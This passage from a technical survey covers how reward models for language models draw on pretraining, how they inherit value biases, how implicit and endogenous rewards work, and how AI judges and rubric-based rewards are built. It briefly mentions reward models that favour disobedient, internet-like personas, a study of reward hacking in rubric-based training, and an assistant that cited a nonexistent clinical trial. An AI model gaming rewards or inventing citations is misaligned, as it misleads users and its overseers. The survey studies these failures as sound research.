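All six share the same pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers raised the average from 72.9% to 84.2%. This gain is as large as that across three generations of Qwen and required no further pretraining and no comparisons between answers. Most of the gain was in safety and hard chat, which Ahrabian and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning data with many similar examples.

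So a reward model's quality does not come from pretraining alone, but what fine-tuning contributes is less clear. It may teach the model something new about good answers, such as when to refuse a request. Or it may rearrange what the model already represents, so that a scoring layer can be trained to use it with 7,000 comparisons. If rearrangement is the explanation, the gap should shrink as the preference dataset grows, but we can't test that with one small dataset.

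The later training stages of Tülu 3 made it a worse starting point for a reward model. Preference optimization, which trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, lowered the score by 2.6 points, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered it by another 1.4. The reasoning score ended slightly below that of the purely pretrained model. The reinforcement learning was meant to improve mathematics, but more than two thirds of the reasoning pairs test code. At least in this model family, the best chatbot is therefore not always the best starting point for a reward model.

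*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with similar results. It asks reward models to pick the one correct answer out of four, mostly for unpublished questions from real users. Reward models built on Tülu 3 8B and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had different strengths, even though those two models came from the same pretrained network. In mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the preference data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which belongs to a family of models strong at mathematics, beat those built on Llama models ten times the size.

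Training on preferences can still make a large difference to the overall score. The company Skywork built two generations of reward model on Llama 3.1 8B. The first scored 73.1% on the new test and the second scored 84.1%. The second model's score was the highest in the published ranking, which included reward models with 70 billion parameters.

### Learning from fifteen million votes

If a reward model's quality depends on what it learned before it saw human comparisons, developers could give it its own pretraining stage. Askell and colleagues did this with forum votes in 2021, mainly to reduce the need for human labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and Fudan University, studied how far the gains from this pretraining extend. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and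 72 billion parameters to predict which answer in each pair had more votes. They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets unrelated to the site.

The results depended on what the test measured:

- **Planted flaws.** Some tests pair a good answer with one that contains an inserted factual error, or with a well-written answer to a slightly different question. Models of every size improved steadily with more data.
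- **Checkable answers.** On six tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, size decided whether the votes helped at all. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder ones, including graduate-level science questions. The largest improved on all six.
- **Opinions.** These tests used the choices of ordinary users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, as well as those of trained annotators and GPT-4. More data did not help a model of any size, and there was little difference between the two larger models.

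Wang and colleagues suspected that writing style was hiding progress on the opinion tests. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They picked the more popular answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Accuracy on the pairs with a shorter winner then rose slowly with more data, and larger models relied less on length and formatting. But Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 tend to reward those features, so a model that learned to ignore them could lose points. After adjusting for style, the researchers found that the largest model did beat the 7-billion-parameter model on two of the three opinion tests. More training data still did not help, and they could not fully explain why.

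The limit is easier to see after further training on ordinary preference data. The table gives style-adjusted accuracy for reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on about 800,000 preference pairs. The model in the last column was trained on the forum votes first.

| Test | 7 billion | 72 billion | 72 billion, votes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of Chatbot Arena users | 66.2 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
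| GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness | 78.7 | 79.3 | 80.9 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 62.1 | 64.3 | 65.4 |
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
| Code (HumanEvalPack) | 65.4 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Mathematics, PPE benchmark | 79.0 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics, RM-Bench benchmark | 76.6 | 87.8 | 86.2 |

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold added 11 points on expert knowledge and on one of the mathematics tests, but only 2 on the choices of Chatbot Arena users. A likely reason for that small gain is noise in the users' choices. A conflict between forum votes and users' tastes cannot explain it, because the models in the first two columns never trained on the votes. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had likewise found that on comparisons of helpfulness, doubling the data raised accuracy about twice as much as doubling the model size did. Richer representations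 help most when a judgment depends on knowing a fact, and developers can often check such facts with a program instead of a reward model.

The extra stage of training helped more when preference data were scarce. With only 7,000 comparisons, it raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on code from 60.8% to 69.3%, but with 800,000, the gain was just over 1 point. Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter policy with two reward models that differed only in this stage. On the company's own tests, the extra stage raised the policy's score by 8 points for code, 5 for instruction following and 1 for open questions. This comparison isolates the effect of a better reward model fairly well, but it includes only one pair of runs, and AI judges scored the answers.

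A side experiment by Wang and colleagues is better evidence about pretraining than their main results. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. It scored 83.3% on RewardBench, against 84.4% for a model trained on the same number of pairs from the whole site, and the two predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena users equally well. Votes on mathematics answers can teach a model very little about tact or safety, so it is more likely that the language model already represented some general quality of good answers and that training used the votes to locate it. The source of the pairs still mattered, since training on pairs from Reddit gave 77.0% and on pairs from Quora 69.0%.

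Reward models can also be pretrained on data other than votes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a large-scale pretraining stage in which the reward model learns to tell the outputs of different policies apart, and reports that performance improves predictably with scale. WorldPM's 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in ordinary pretraining, so there may be room for more pretraining of either kind.

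### What a frozen network already contains

Reward model training normally adjusts the whole network, so a good result does not show how much came from pretraining. A cleaner test is to freeze the language model and train only a small scoring network on the vectors it computes. The scoring network can combine only the information about the text that those vectors already contain.

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) did this with the 2,048-number vectors of Gemma 2B. The scoring network had fewer than 0.6 million parameters and trained in 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B itself took well over an hour on a graphics card, even with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The experiments used questions from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000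 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%.

On harmlessness, the frozen vectors worked as well as Gemma 2B fine-tuned with LoRA, but on helpfulness they did worse, and the gap grew as the labels became cleaner and more plentiful. When labels were few or very noisy, the frozen version did as well or better, presumably because it had fewer parameters that could fit the noise. It also beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 in every condition, so a small scoring network on a newer language model worked better than fine-tuning an old one.

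This experiment supports the view that much of the preference information is present before reward model training begins, more so for harmlessness than for helpfulness. But the labels came from another reward model instead of people. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma's vectors contain information about what such a model rewards, which may be simpler than what people want.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, looked for the information in more detail. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a tone. The method has three steps:

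1. Run preferred and rejected answers through a frozen chat model, and record how often each direction is active for either kind.
2. Keep the 128 directions that are more typical of preferred answers and the 128 that are more typical of rejected ones.
3. Measure how strongly a new answer's vector points along each of the 256 directions, and train a small network to turn these measurements into a score.

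With Gemma-2-9B and about 1,000 labeled examples for each task, the resulting reward models reached 94.4% accuracy on a safety dataset, 90.2% on attempts to provoke bad behavior and 93.6% on truthfulness. They had only 0.13 million trained parameters, but mostly outscored standard reward models with hundreds of times as many.

In the control tests, using the whole vector instead of the chosen directions gave almost the same accuracy (94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%). Even random directions gave 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. The information seems to be spread so widely through the vector that almost any 256 directions capture most of it, and choosing them carefully adds 1 to 3 points. Liu and colleagues argue that the chosen directions work better on new text, because policies trained on data filtered with those directions did 0.3 to 1.2 points better than policies trained on data filtered with the whole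 vector.

These tasks are narrow, and a high score on them does not mean that a frozen network also represents which of two honest, harmless essays is better. Gemma-2-9B's developer had already safety-tuned it to refuse dangerous requests, so it is not very surprising that the model represents danger in a form that is easy to read.

### The values that come along

A reward model inherits value biases as well as skill from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love"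 highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues measured the pattern with a word list from psychology that sorts terms into agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Across 54 versions of the question, Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the models were not simply scoring the same words highly whatever the question. The researchers describe the difference as medium in size.

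They found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave to these words before any reward model training. It appeared in both the chat models and the versions that had only been pretrained, and among chat models it generally grew with size. A reward computed directly from the difference between the two families' probabilities also showed the split.

The researchers then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With other data, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. That many did not close the gap for reward models built on Qwen, which leaned even further toward communion than Gemma's. A large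 gap also remained between two published reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method deliberately preserves the original model's ability to generate text.

This may happen because the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts scores only as far as the comparisons require. If few pairs set freedom against love, many different scoring rules fit the data equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the network's starting weights. More data help to the extent that they include such pairs. Reward models with similar accuracy on a benchmark can therefore disagree on matters it does not test.

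It is hard to tell how much these differences matter in practice. One-word answers are very different from the paragraphs that people usually compare, and scores for unusual text can be erratic. But the pattern held across ten reward models and dozens of questions, which erratic scores would not produce. Christian and colleagues did not train policies against these reward models, so they could not show that a chatbot's advice would change.

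### Personas and instructions

A similar problem arises when two qualities occur together in the training data but not in later data. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested for this with 69 pairs of datasets. They trained a reward model on one dataset in each pair, usually starting from Meta's LLaMA-30B, and tested it on the other. They wanted to learn whether a reward model trained on answers people can check would also accurately judge answers people cannot check.

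Many of the reward models did well on tasks that differed from their training. One trained to judge Python programs judged answers to US history questions correctly 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another, trained on easy visual puzzles, was right 75% of the time on much harder ones. These results suggest, but do not prove, that the network had learned to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

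Other pairs of datasets tested that conclusion directly. In one, the instruction was to avoid capitals when naming an animal that barks, with a note that using capitals would earn the responder $100. The reward model often scored the answer in capitals higher. It also gave high scores to helpful, accurate answers when the instruction was to give a wrong one, and to answers with typical human errors of reasoning. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the reward models favored personas that resemble internet text, and a person writing online might well use capitals to earn $100.

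They checked this idea against a rule that picks the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one the pretrained model predicts better. LLaMA-30B's reward models agreed with the rule on 70% of the test pairs but chose the answer that correctly followed instructions on only 66%. The researchers first suspected that training had taught the reward models to use low perplexity as a shortcut. However, how well the shortcut worked on the training data only weakly predicted how much the reward models' mistakes overlapped with the rule's. The researchers also suggest that training more easily finds features that are common in pretraining text, but they say the evidence for this is weak.

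Larger models did better when the new dataset was merely different or harder, but not, on average, when it was designed to expose a wrong rule. Those failures came from what the models learned from the original data rather than from a lack of ability. LLaMA-30B could learn most of the test tasks almost perfectly from a few hundred direct examples, so it was able to represent the right distinction.

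Methods that read the existing representations did somewhat better than ordinary fine-tuning. The best of them averages the vectors of good answers and bad answers separately, then scores a new answer by how closely its vector aligns with the difference between the two averages. On the 15 hardest pairs of datasets, its accuracy on familiar data was 86%, against 94% for fine-tuning, but when the data changed, it beat the perplexity rule by a wider margin than fine-tuning did. It was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 pairs.

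WorldPM later found that larger models with more data rely less on length and formatting, which suggests that some shortcuts fade with scale. Precise instructions remain difficult for reward models. One group of questions in RewardBench 2 adds a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" and offers four answers, only one of which obeys it. The best reward model in the published ranking chose correctly 66% of the time and most scored below 50%, although many of the same models were over 90% accurate at spotting off-topic answers. WorldPM's largest models also did much worse on checkable instructions than on mathematics, as the table above shows. None of these tests repeats the $100 offer or the human reasoning errors with newer models, so better models or better data might have fixed those failures.

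### Is judging easier than doing?

One optimistic argument about AI alignment is that judging is easier to learn than doing, so a model's ability to tell good outcomes from bad should hold up in new situations even better than its ability to bring them about. Several points support this argument. A reward model is often just a small layer on top of a language model, which suggests that judging requires little beyond what the language model has already learned. Text is full of people discussing what they value, so a model can learn values from pretraining with almost no extra training. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and criticizing a film is easier than making one. Children know what they want long before they know how to get it. Finally, a judge can be cautious when unsure by assuming the worst, whereas an agent still has to act.

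The experiments with frozen networks support the claim about pretraining, because a network with 0.13 million trainable parameters could not have learned from 1,000 examples what makes an answer safe or true unless the language model already represented it. The success of the votes from the mathematics board is further evidence for the claim.

The small scoring layer is weaker evidence than it looks that judging takes little ability, because it sits on billions of parameters that have already processed the answer, and most developers adjust those parameters too. Judging answers that are either right or wrong also took considerable ability. Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nothing useful about such answers from 15 million votes, and Malik and colleagues found that the reward models good at judging mathematics came from language models good at doing it. The comparison with proofs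 assumes that the judge can check each step in turn, but a scalar reward model reads the answer once and outputs a number.

Being cautious about unfamiliar answers also requires a reward model that reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Clymer and colleagues measured the gap between their reward models' stated probabilities and the actual rate of correct answers on the 15 hardest pairs of datasets. For ordinary fine-tuning, the typical gap was 37 percentage points.

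The two studies of inherited preferences make a different point, which is that pretraining supplies many possible standards of judgment, and a limited set of comparisons may not be enough to select the one people intended. The studies do not show that language models fail to understand human values, since Llama and Gemma both represent love and freedom well enough, and LLaMA-30B could learn to recognize disobedience. A model with richer representations has more possible standards, including the right one, so its training needs comparisons that distinguish the right one from the others.

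None of these experiments compares judging and doing in the same model, on the same tasks and with the same amount of training, so the claim that judging is easier remains largely untested. Reinforcement learning is also more demanding than these tests because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, a reward model used for training has to generalize well in the worst case, not just on average.

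## Rewards read from a language model's probabilities or written verdicts

A scoring layer added to a language model is useless until developers train it on examples. Developers can also get a reward from the model's normal output, either by computing it from the probabilities the model gives to an answer's tokens or by asking the model for a verdict in words. If pretraining already provides most of what a judge needs, both methods should work with little further training.

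### The reward inside a policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on comparisons with neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The method, DPO for short, starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which turns any reward into its ideal policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns the policy back into the reward:

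$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is impractical to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. With the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the ideal one, the loss becomes

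$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

This is the usual loss for a reward model, except that the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, replaces the score. Training on this loss fits a reward model and a policy at the same time, because they are the same network. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the method can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

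With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 1.0 between two answers again corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in their relative probability. If the better answer is 200 tokens long, making each of its tokens about 5% more likely on average is enough to produce this factor. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO did, and it matched or beat PPO on summaries and dialogue.

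Before DPO training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the implicit reward of every answer is zero. The comparisons supply the whole reward, and pretraining affects only how well it carries over to new answers. The formula therefore does not support reading the paper's subtitle, which calls a language model "secretly a reward model", as a claim about what pretraining has taught the model.

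### A reward without comparisons

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that ordinary next-token training leaves a usable reward model inside every language model. They call this reward model's output the endogenous reward.

Li and colleagues argue from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and each token is one of their choices. A Q-function gives the total reward expected after each possible choice. In their version, experts choose with some randomness, and the probability of a token is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more randomness. A language model's token probabilities have a similar form, since each is proportional to the exponential of the token's logit, the number that the output layer assigns to it. Inverse reinforcement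 learning and next-token training both look for the numbers that make the training text most likely, so the logits can serve as the Q-function.

The reward for a single token is then its value minus the value of the position it leads to:

$$\hat r(s_h,a_h)=Q(s_h,a_h)-V(s_{h+1})=\alpha\log\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1})$$

$$V(s)=\alpha\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Here $s_h$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, $a_h$ is the next token, and $\hat\pi$ is the language model. When the rewards for all the tokens are added up, every $V$ except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

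$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

The endogenous reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt by how likely the model was to write them. This is close to the perplexity rule that Clymer and colleagues used to show that reward models favored text resembling internet text.

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about this reward, both under strong assumptions. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the training data have to be near-optimal demonstrations by experts. That may be reasonable for a carefully chosen set of good answers, but not for the open web. The language model must also match the experts closely. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the model's and the experts' log-probabilities for any token in any context, and $H$ the number of tokens in an answer. By the first theorem, the preference probabilities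 from the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$. With 500 tokens, $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this limit is 2.5, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee an error below 0.1, the model would have to match every log-probability to within 0.0004.

The second theorem compares the language model with a policy trained on its endogenous reward. The language model's shortfall from the experts is at most proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$, and the trained policy's is at most proportional to $H\varepsilon$. The reasoning behind the language model's extra factor of $H$ is that an imitator's small mistakes lead it into unfamiliar text, where it makes more of them. Both results are upper limits, so the smaller one does not prove that the trained policy is better.

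### How a model can improve on its own reward

It seems odd that a model could learn anything from a reward that only reports its own probabilities. The RLHF solution shows what happens. If the reward is $\alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ and the reference model is $\hat\pi$ itself, the ideal policy is

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\hat\pi(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose the model is twice as likely to write answer A as answer B. After training, it is 4 times as likely to write A if $\alpha=\beta$, and 1,024 times as likely if $\alpha=9\beta$. The order of the answers never changes. Training adds no information and only makes the model write the answers that were already most likely more consistently.

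Training on the endogenous reward can still help by removing many occasional slips. A model with a 0.1% chance of a fatal slip at each token gets through 1,000 tokens without one only 37% of the time, even if its most likely answer is correct. But the training makes things worse when the most likely answer is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat half the time. If the misconception is the most common answer in the training text, the endogenous reward favors it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk of reinforcing biases. They also show that repeating the process gains nothing, because the trained policy is already the best one for the reward derived from it.

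Li and colleagues took the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs. The reward was higher for the better answer 70.2% of the time, about as often as with a leading scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters (70.1%). It did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) but not much better than guessing on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). When the same Qwen model judged the answers in writing, it scored between 44.2% and 64.6%, but it was told to reply with a single word or number, so it could not reason first. Alibaba had also tuned this chat model after pretraining, so the result does not show what pretraining alone provides.

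The tests also used a slightly different reward from the one in the theorems. Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, and in their reinforcement learning run the first 45 tokens of an answer had about 90% of the total weight. With such weights the $V$ terms no longer cancel, so the reward depends partly on $V$, which next-token training does not determine. Adding the same constant to all the logits at one position changes $V$ there but does not change the probabilities.

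In that run, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with its endogenous reward, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on a competition for strong high-school students to 10.7 points on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. The reward mostly concerns the first 45 tokens, so it can hardly measure whether the later steps of a solution are correct. In the example they print, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from tidier answers.

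### When wording stands in for meaning

Scalar and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. The only difference is that a scalar model computes the reward from the vector at the end of the answer, while an implicit model computes it from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that this small difference can have large effects.

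In their simplest experiment, the preferred answers agreed with a statement and the rejected answers disagreed with it. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank the original answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the scalar reward models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The cause is that the probabilities at each position must add up to one, so making one token more likely makes others less likely. If training raises the probability of "Yes" at the start of an answer, "Absolutely" may become less likely even though it means much the same, and an answer that starts with it then gets a lower reward. A scoring layer avoids this problem because it computes the reward only from the answer's vector, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. For a simplified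 case with one-token answers and a frozen network, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance, however good its vectors are, whereas a scalar reward model can rank them correctly.

They also trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test | Scalar | Implicit |
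|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit reward models trained on chat judged mathematics and code better than scalar ones did, so they are not always worse. Razin and colleagues cannot fully explain this result. The experiment did not include the endogenous reward, which learns from no comparisons, but that reward still depends on exact wording because two phrasings of the same idea can have very different probabilities.

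These results qualify the argument about rich representations. A language model represents similar meanings with similar vectors. A scoring layer benefits from this directly because it reads the vectors themselves, but an implicit reward is computed from token probabilities, and some of the benefit is lost when the vectors are converted to probabilities.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out another explanation, that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. As an implicit reward model, it identified the correct route 99.3% of the time on new networks, but it could not write a single correct one. Judging was far easier than writing for this model, at least on an artificial task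 chosen because its answers are easy to check but generally hard to find.

### AI feedback

A language model can also write a verdict on which answer is better. Anthropic used this in Constitutional AI, a method it published in December 2022. People wrote a list of principles, and a language model compared answers according to them. These comparisons replaced human comparisons of harmlessness in training a reward model. Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

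AI feedback still depends on human feedback. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the models making the comparisons had been trained on human feedback to follow instructions, and that people wrote the criteria. Li and colleagues add that the approach assumes the judge's opinions are a good substitute for human values, and that a judge can pass on its stylistic biases.

The approach also works outside language. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, used language models to train agents in four settings: difficult web tasks, the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and a simulated robot arm. The agents never received the true reward. The researchers compared four ways to get a reward from a language model instead:

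- **A number.** The model rates what the agent has just observed.
- **Comparisons.** The model sees two moments from the agent's attempts and picks the one that shows more progress. A reward model then learns from these choices, as in the 2017 experiments with human contractors.
- **Code.** The model writes a program that computes the reward.
- **Vectors.** The reward is the similarity between the vector for the observation and the vector for a description of the goal.

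Comparisons were the only method that worked in all four settings, and the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on human-designed rewards. Direct ratings were nearly as good on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack. The vectors gave the worst results overall. So whether the information in a language model's vectors makes a good reward depends heavily on how it is extracted.

Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model choose the actions directly. They used GPT-4o, a stronger model than the Llama 3 and PaliGemma models that made the comparisons, but it matched the trained agents only on the web tasks. This may be partly because language models did badly when asked which observation would follow an action in these worlds, or which action had led to an observation. A model that only provides the reward doesn't need that knowledge, because the agent can learn how to act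 by trial and error. In a small test world with a locked door, the reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door, and the agent worked out how to do both.

This supports the view that judging is easier than doing, although the comparison favors judging because the agents could practice, unlike GPT-4o. The researchers report that training a language model to act was much less efficient than training an agent on the model's comparisons, even with similar amounts of computing and experience.

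### Judges that reason first

Early language-model judges were chat models that needed no extra training. In 2025, developers began to train judges with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the answer that people preferred, as recorded in a preference dataset. A program can check this choice, so the reward is verifiable even when the question has no correct answer that a program could check.

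*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a judge of this kind that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. For each question, the model first writes the principles that a good answer should satisfy, then critiques each answer and scores it from 1 to 10. In the first stage of training, the researchers sampled many judgments, discarded those that picked the wrong answer, dropped questions that the model always got right, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining judgments. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the model gave the highest score to the answer people preferred and −1 when it did not.

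Such a judge writes different text on each attempt, so its scores from several attempts can be added up as a vote. Two answers that both get a 7 on the first attempt may total 57 and 52 over eight attempts. A scalar reward model gives the same number every time, so running it again adds nothing. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model to recognize poor critiques, and left the worst half out of the vote.

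They trained a scalar reward model from the same Gemma model on all the compatible data, so the comparison is unusually fair. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Scalar | Reasoning judge, one attempt | Reasoning judge, 32 attempts with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 66.7 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
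| Average | 68.6 | 69.9 | 72.8 |

On a single attempt, reasoning improved the average by only 1.3 points. The scalar model was better on both parts of PPE, and its lead was larger on checkable answers, where written reasoning might seem most useful. Although DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and was trained to reason at length, it did worse on a sample of 300 questions than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had been through only the first stage of training.

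An earlier test suggests that the training helps the model come up with good principles. On difficult chat questions, the untrained Gemma model judged correctly 59.1% of the time, and 64.0% of the time when it wrote its own principles first. Given principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct verdict, it reached 68.0%. The model could apply a good principle but often failed to come up with one, which was also the difficulty with inherited values.

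In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a similar judge. They turned questions with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with known correct verdicts, and rewarded the judge for reaching those verdicts. The judge learned to list criteria, write its own answer for comparison and recheck its first impression. It beat the larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks.

A correct verdict can rest on bad reasoning, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators and found that 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, even from leading models. In one example, the prompt asked for a comforting message to a friend who had lost a job. The judge complained that "I'm so sorry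 to hear" was too somber, while the human annotator objected that the other message minimized the friend's pain. In mathematics, by contrast, the researchers almost never saw a right answer with invalid reasoning, because a number is hard to guess.

The rate of flawed critiques is uncertain, because the researchers used another language model to measure how well the judges' critiques matched the human ones, and a judge may have a sound reason that the annotator didn't mention. But the training results suggest that the problem is real. When Wang and colleagues rewarded judges for raising the same main points as human critics, as well as for the verdict, the verdicts were more accurate than when they rewarded the verdict alone.

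### One answer and its rubric

Developers can give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular question, instead of relying on the judge's own standard. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer. The model sorts the criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls, and gives each a weight. A judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

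One way to turn these decisions into a reward appears in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

The weight $w_k$ of criterion $k$ is negative for things the answer should avoid, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. The reward is always between 0 and 1.

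*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) includes a conversation with a user who is writing about curcumin, a compound in turmeric, as a treatment for Crohn's disease. The assistant had earlier cited a clinical trial that the user cannot find, and the user wants to know whether it exists. The fourth criterion below, the weights and the verdicts are invented, while the other criteria follow OpenAI's rubric.

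| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly retracts the claim about the trial | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Separates evidence on Crohn's disease from evidence on ulcerative colitis | 3 | No | 0 |
| Makes only claims that the user can check | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Is brief | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Invents a citation or link | −4 | No | 4 |

The answer gets 13 of 16 points, for a reward of 0.81. The training algorithm uses that number as it would use a scalar reward model's score.

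The example also shows a weakness of adding up points. *Rubrics as Rewards* defines an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. But an answer that never retracts the claim and does everything else right would score 0.69, higher than the 0.63 for an answer that retracts it but fails both 3-point criteria. To prevent this, developers could give essential criteria much larger weights or make them a condition for any reward.

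A rubric also reduces the knowledge a judge needs. The judge doesn't need to have learned that evidence on ulcerative colitis does not carry over to Crohn's disease if the rubric tells it to check whether the answer makes that distinction. Good results with rubrics are therefore weaker evidence that the judge has rich knowledge, because some of the knowledge comes from the reference answer or from whoever wrote the criteria.

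*Open Rubric System* (2026) adapts the rubric to the answers and has the judge compare them in pairs instead of scoring each separately. It also describes earlier work in which the policy scored itself against a rubric. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics are useful even where a program can check the final answer, because they can penalize faulty steps in a proof that reaches the right result. The survey also cites an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

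### What is new since 2022, and what developers use

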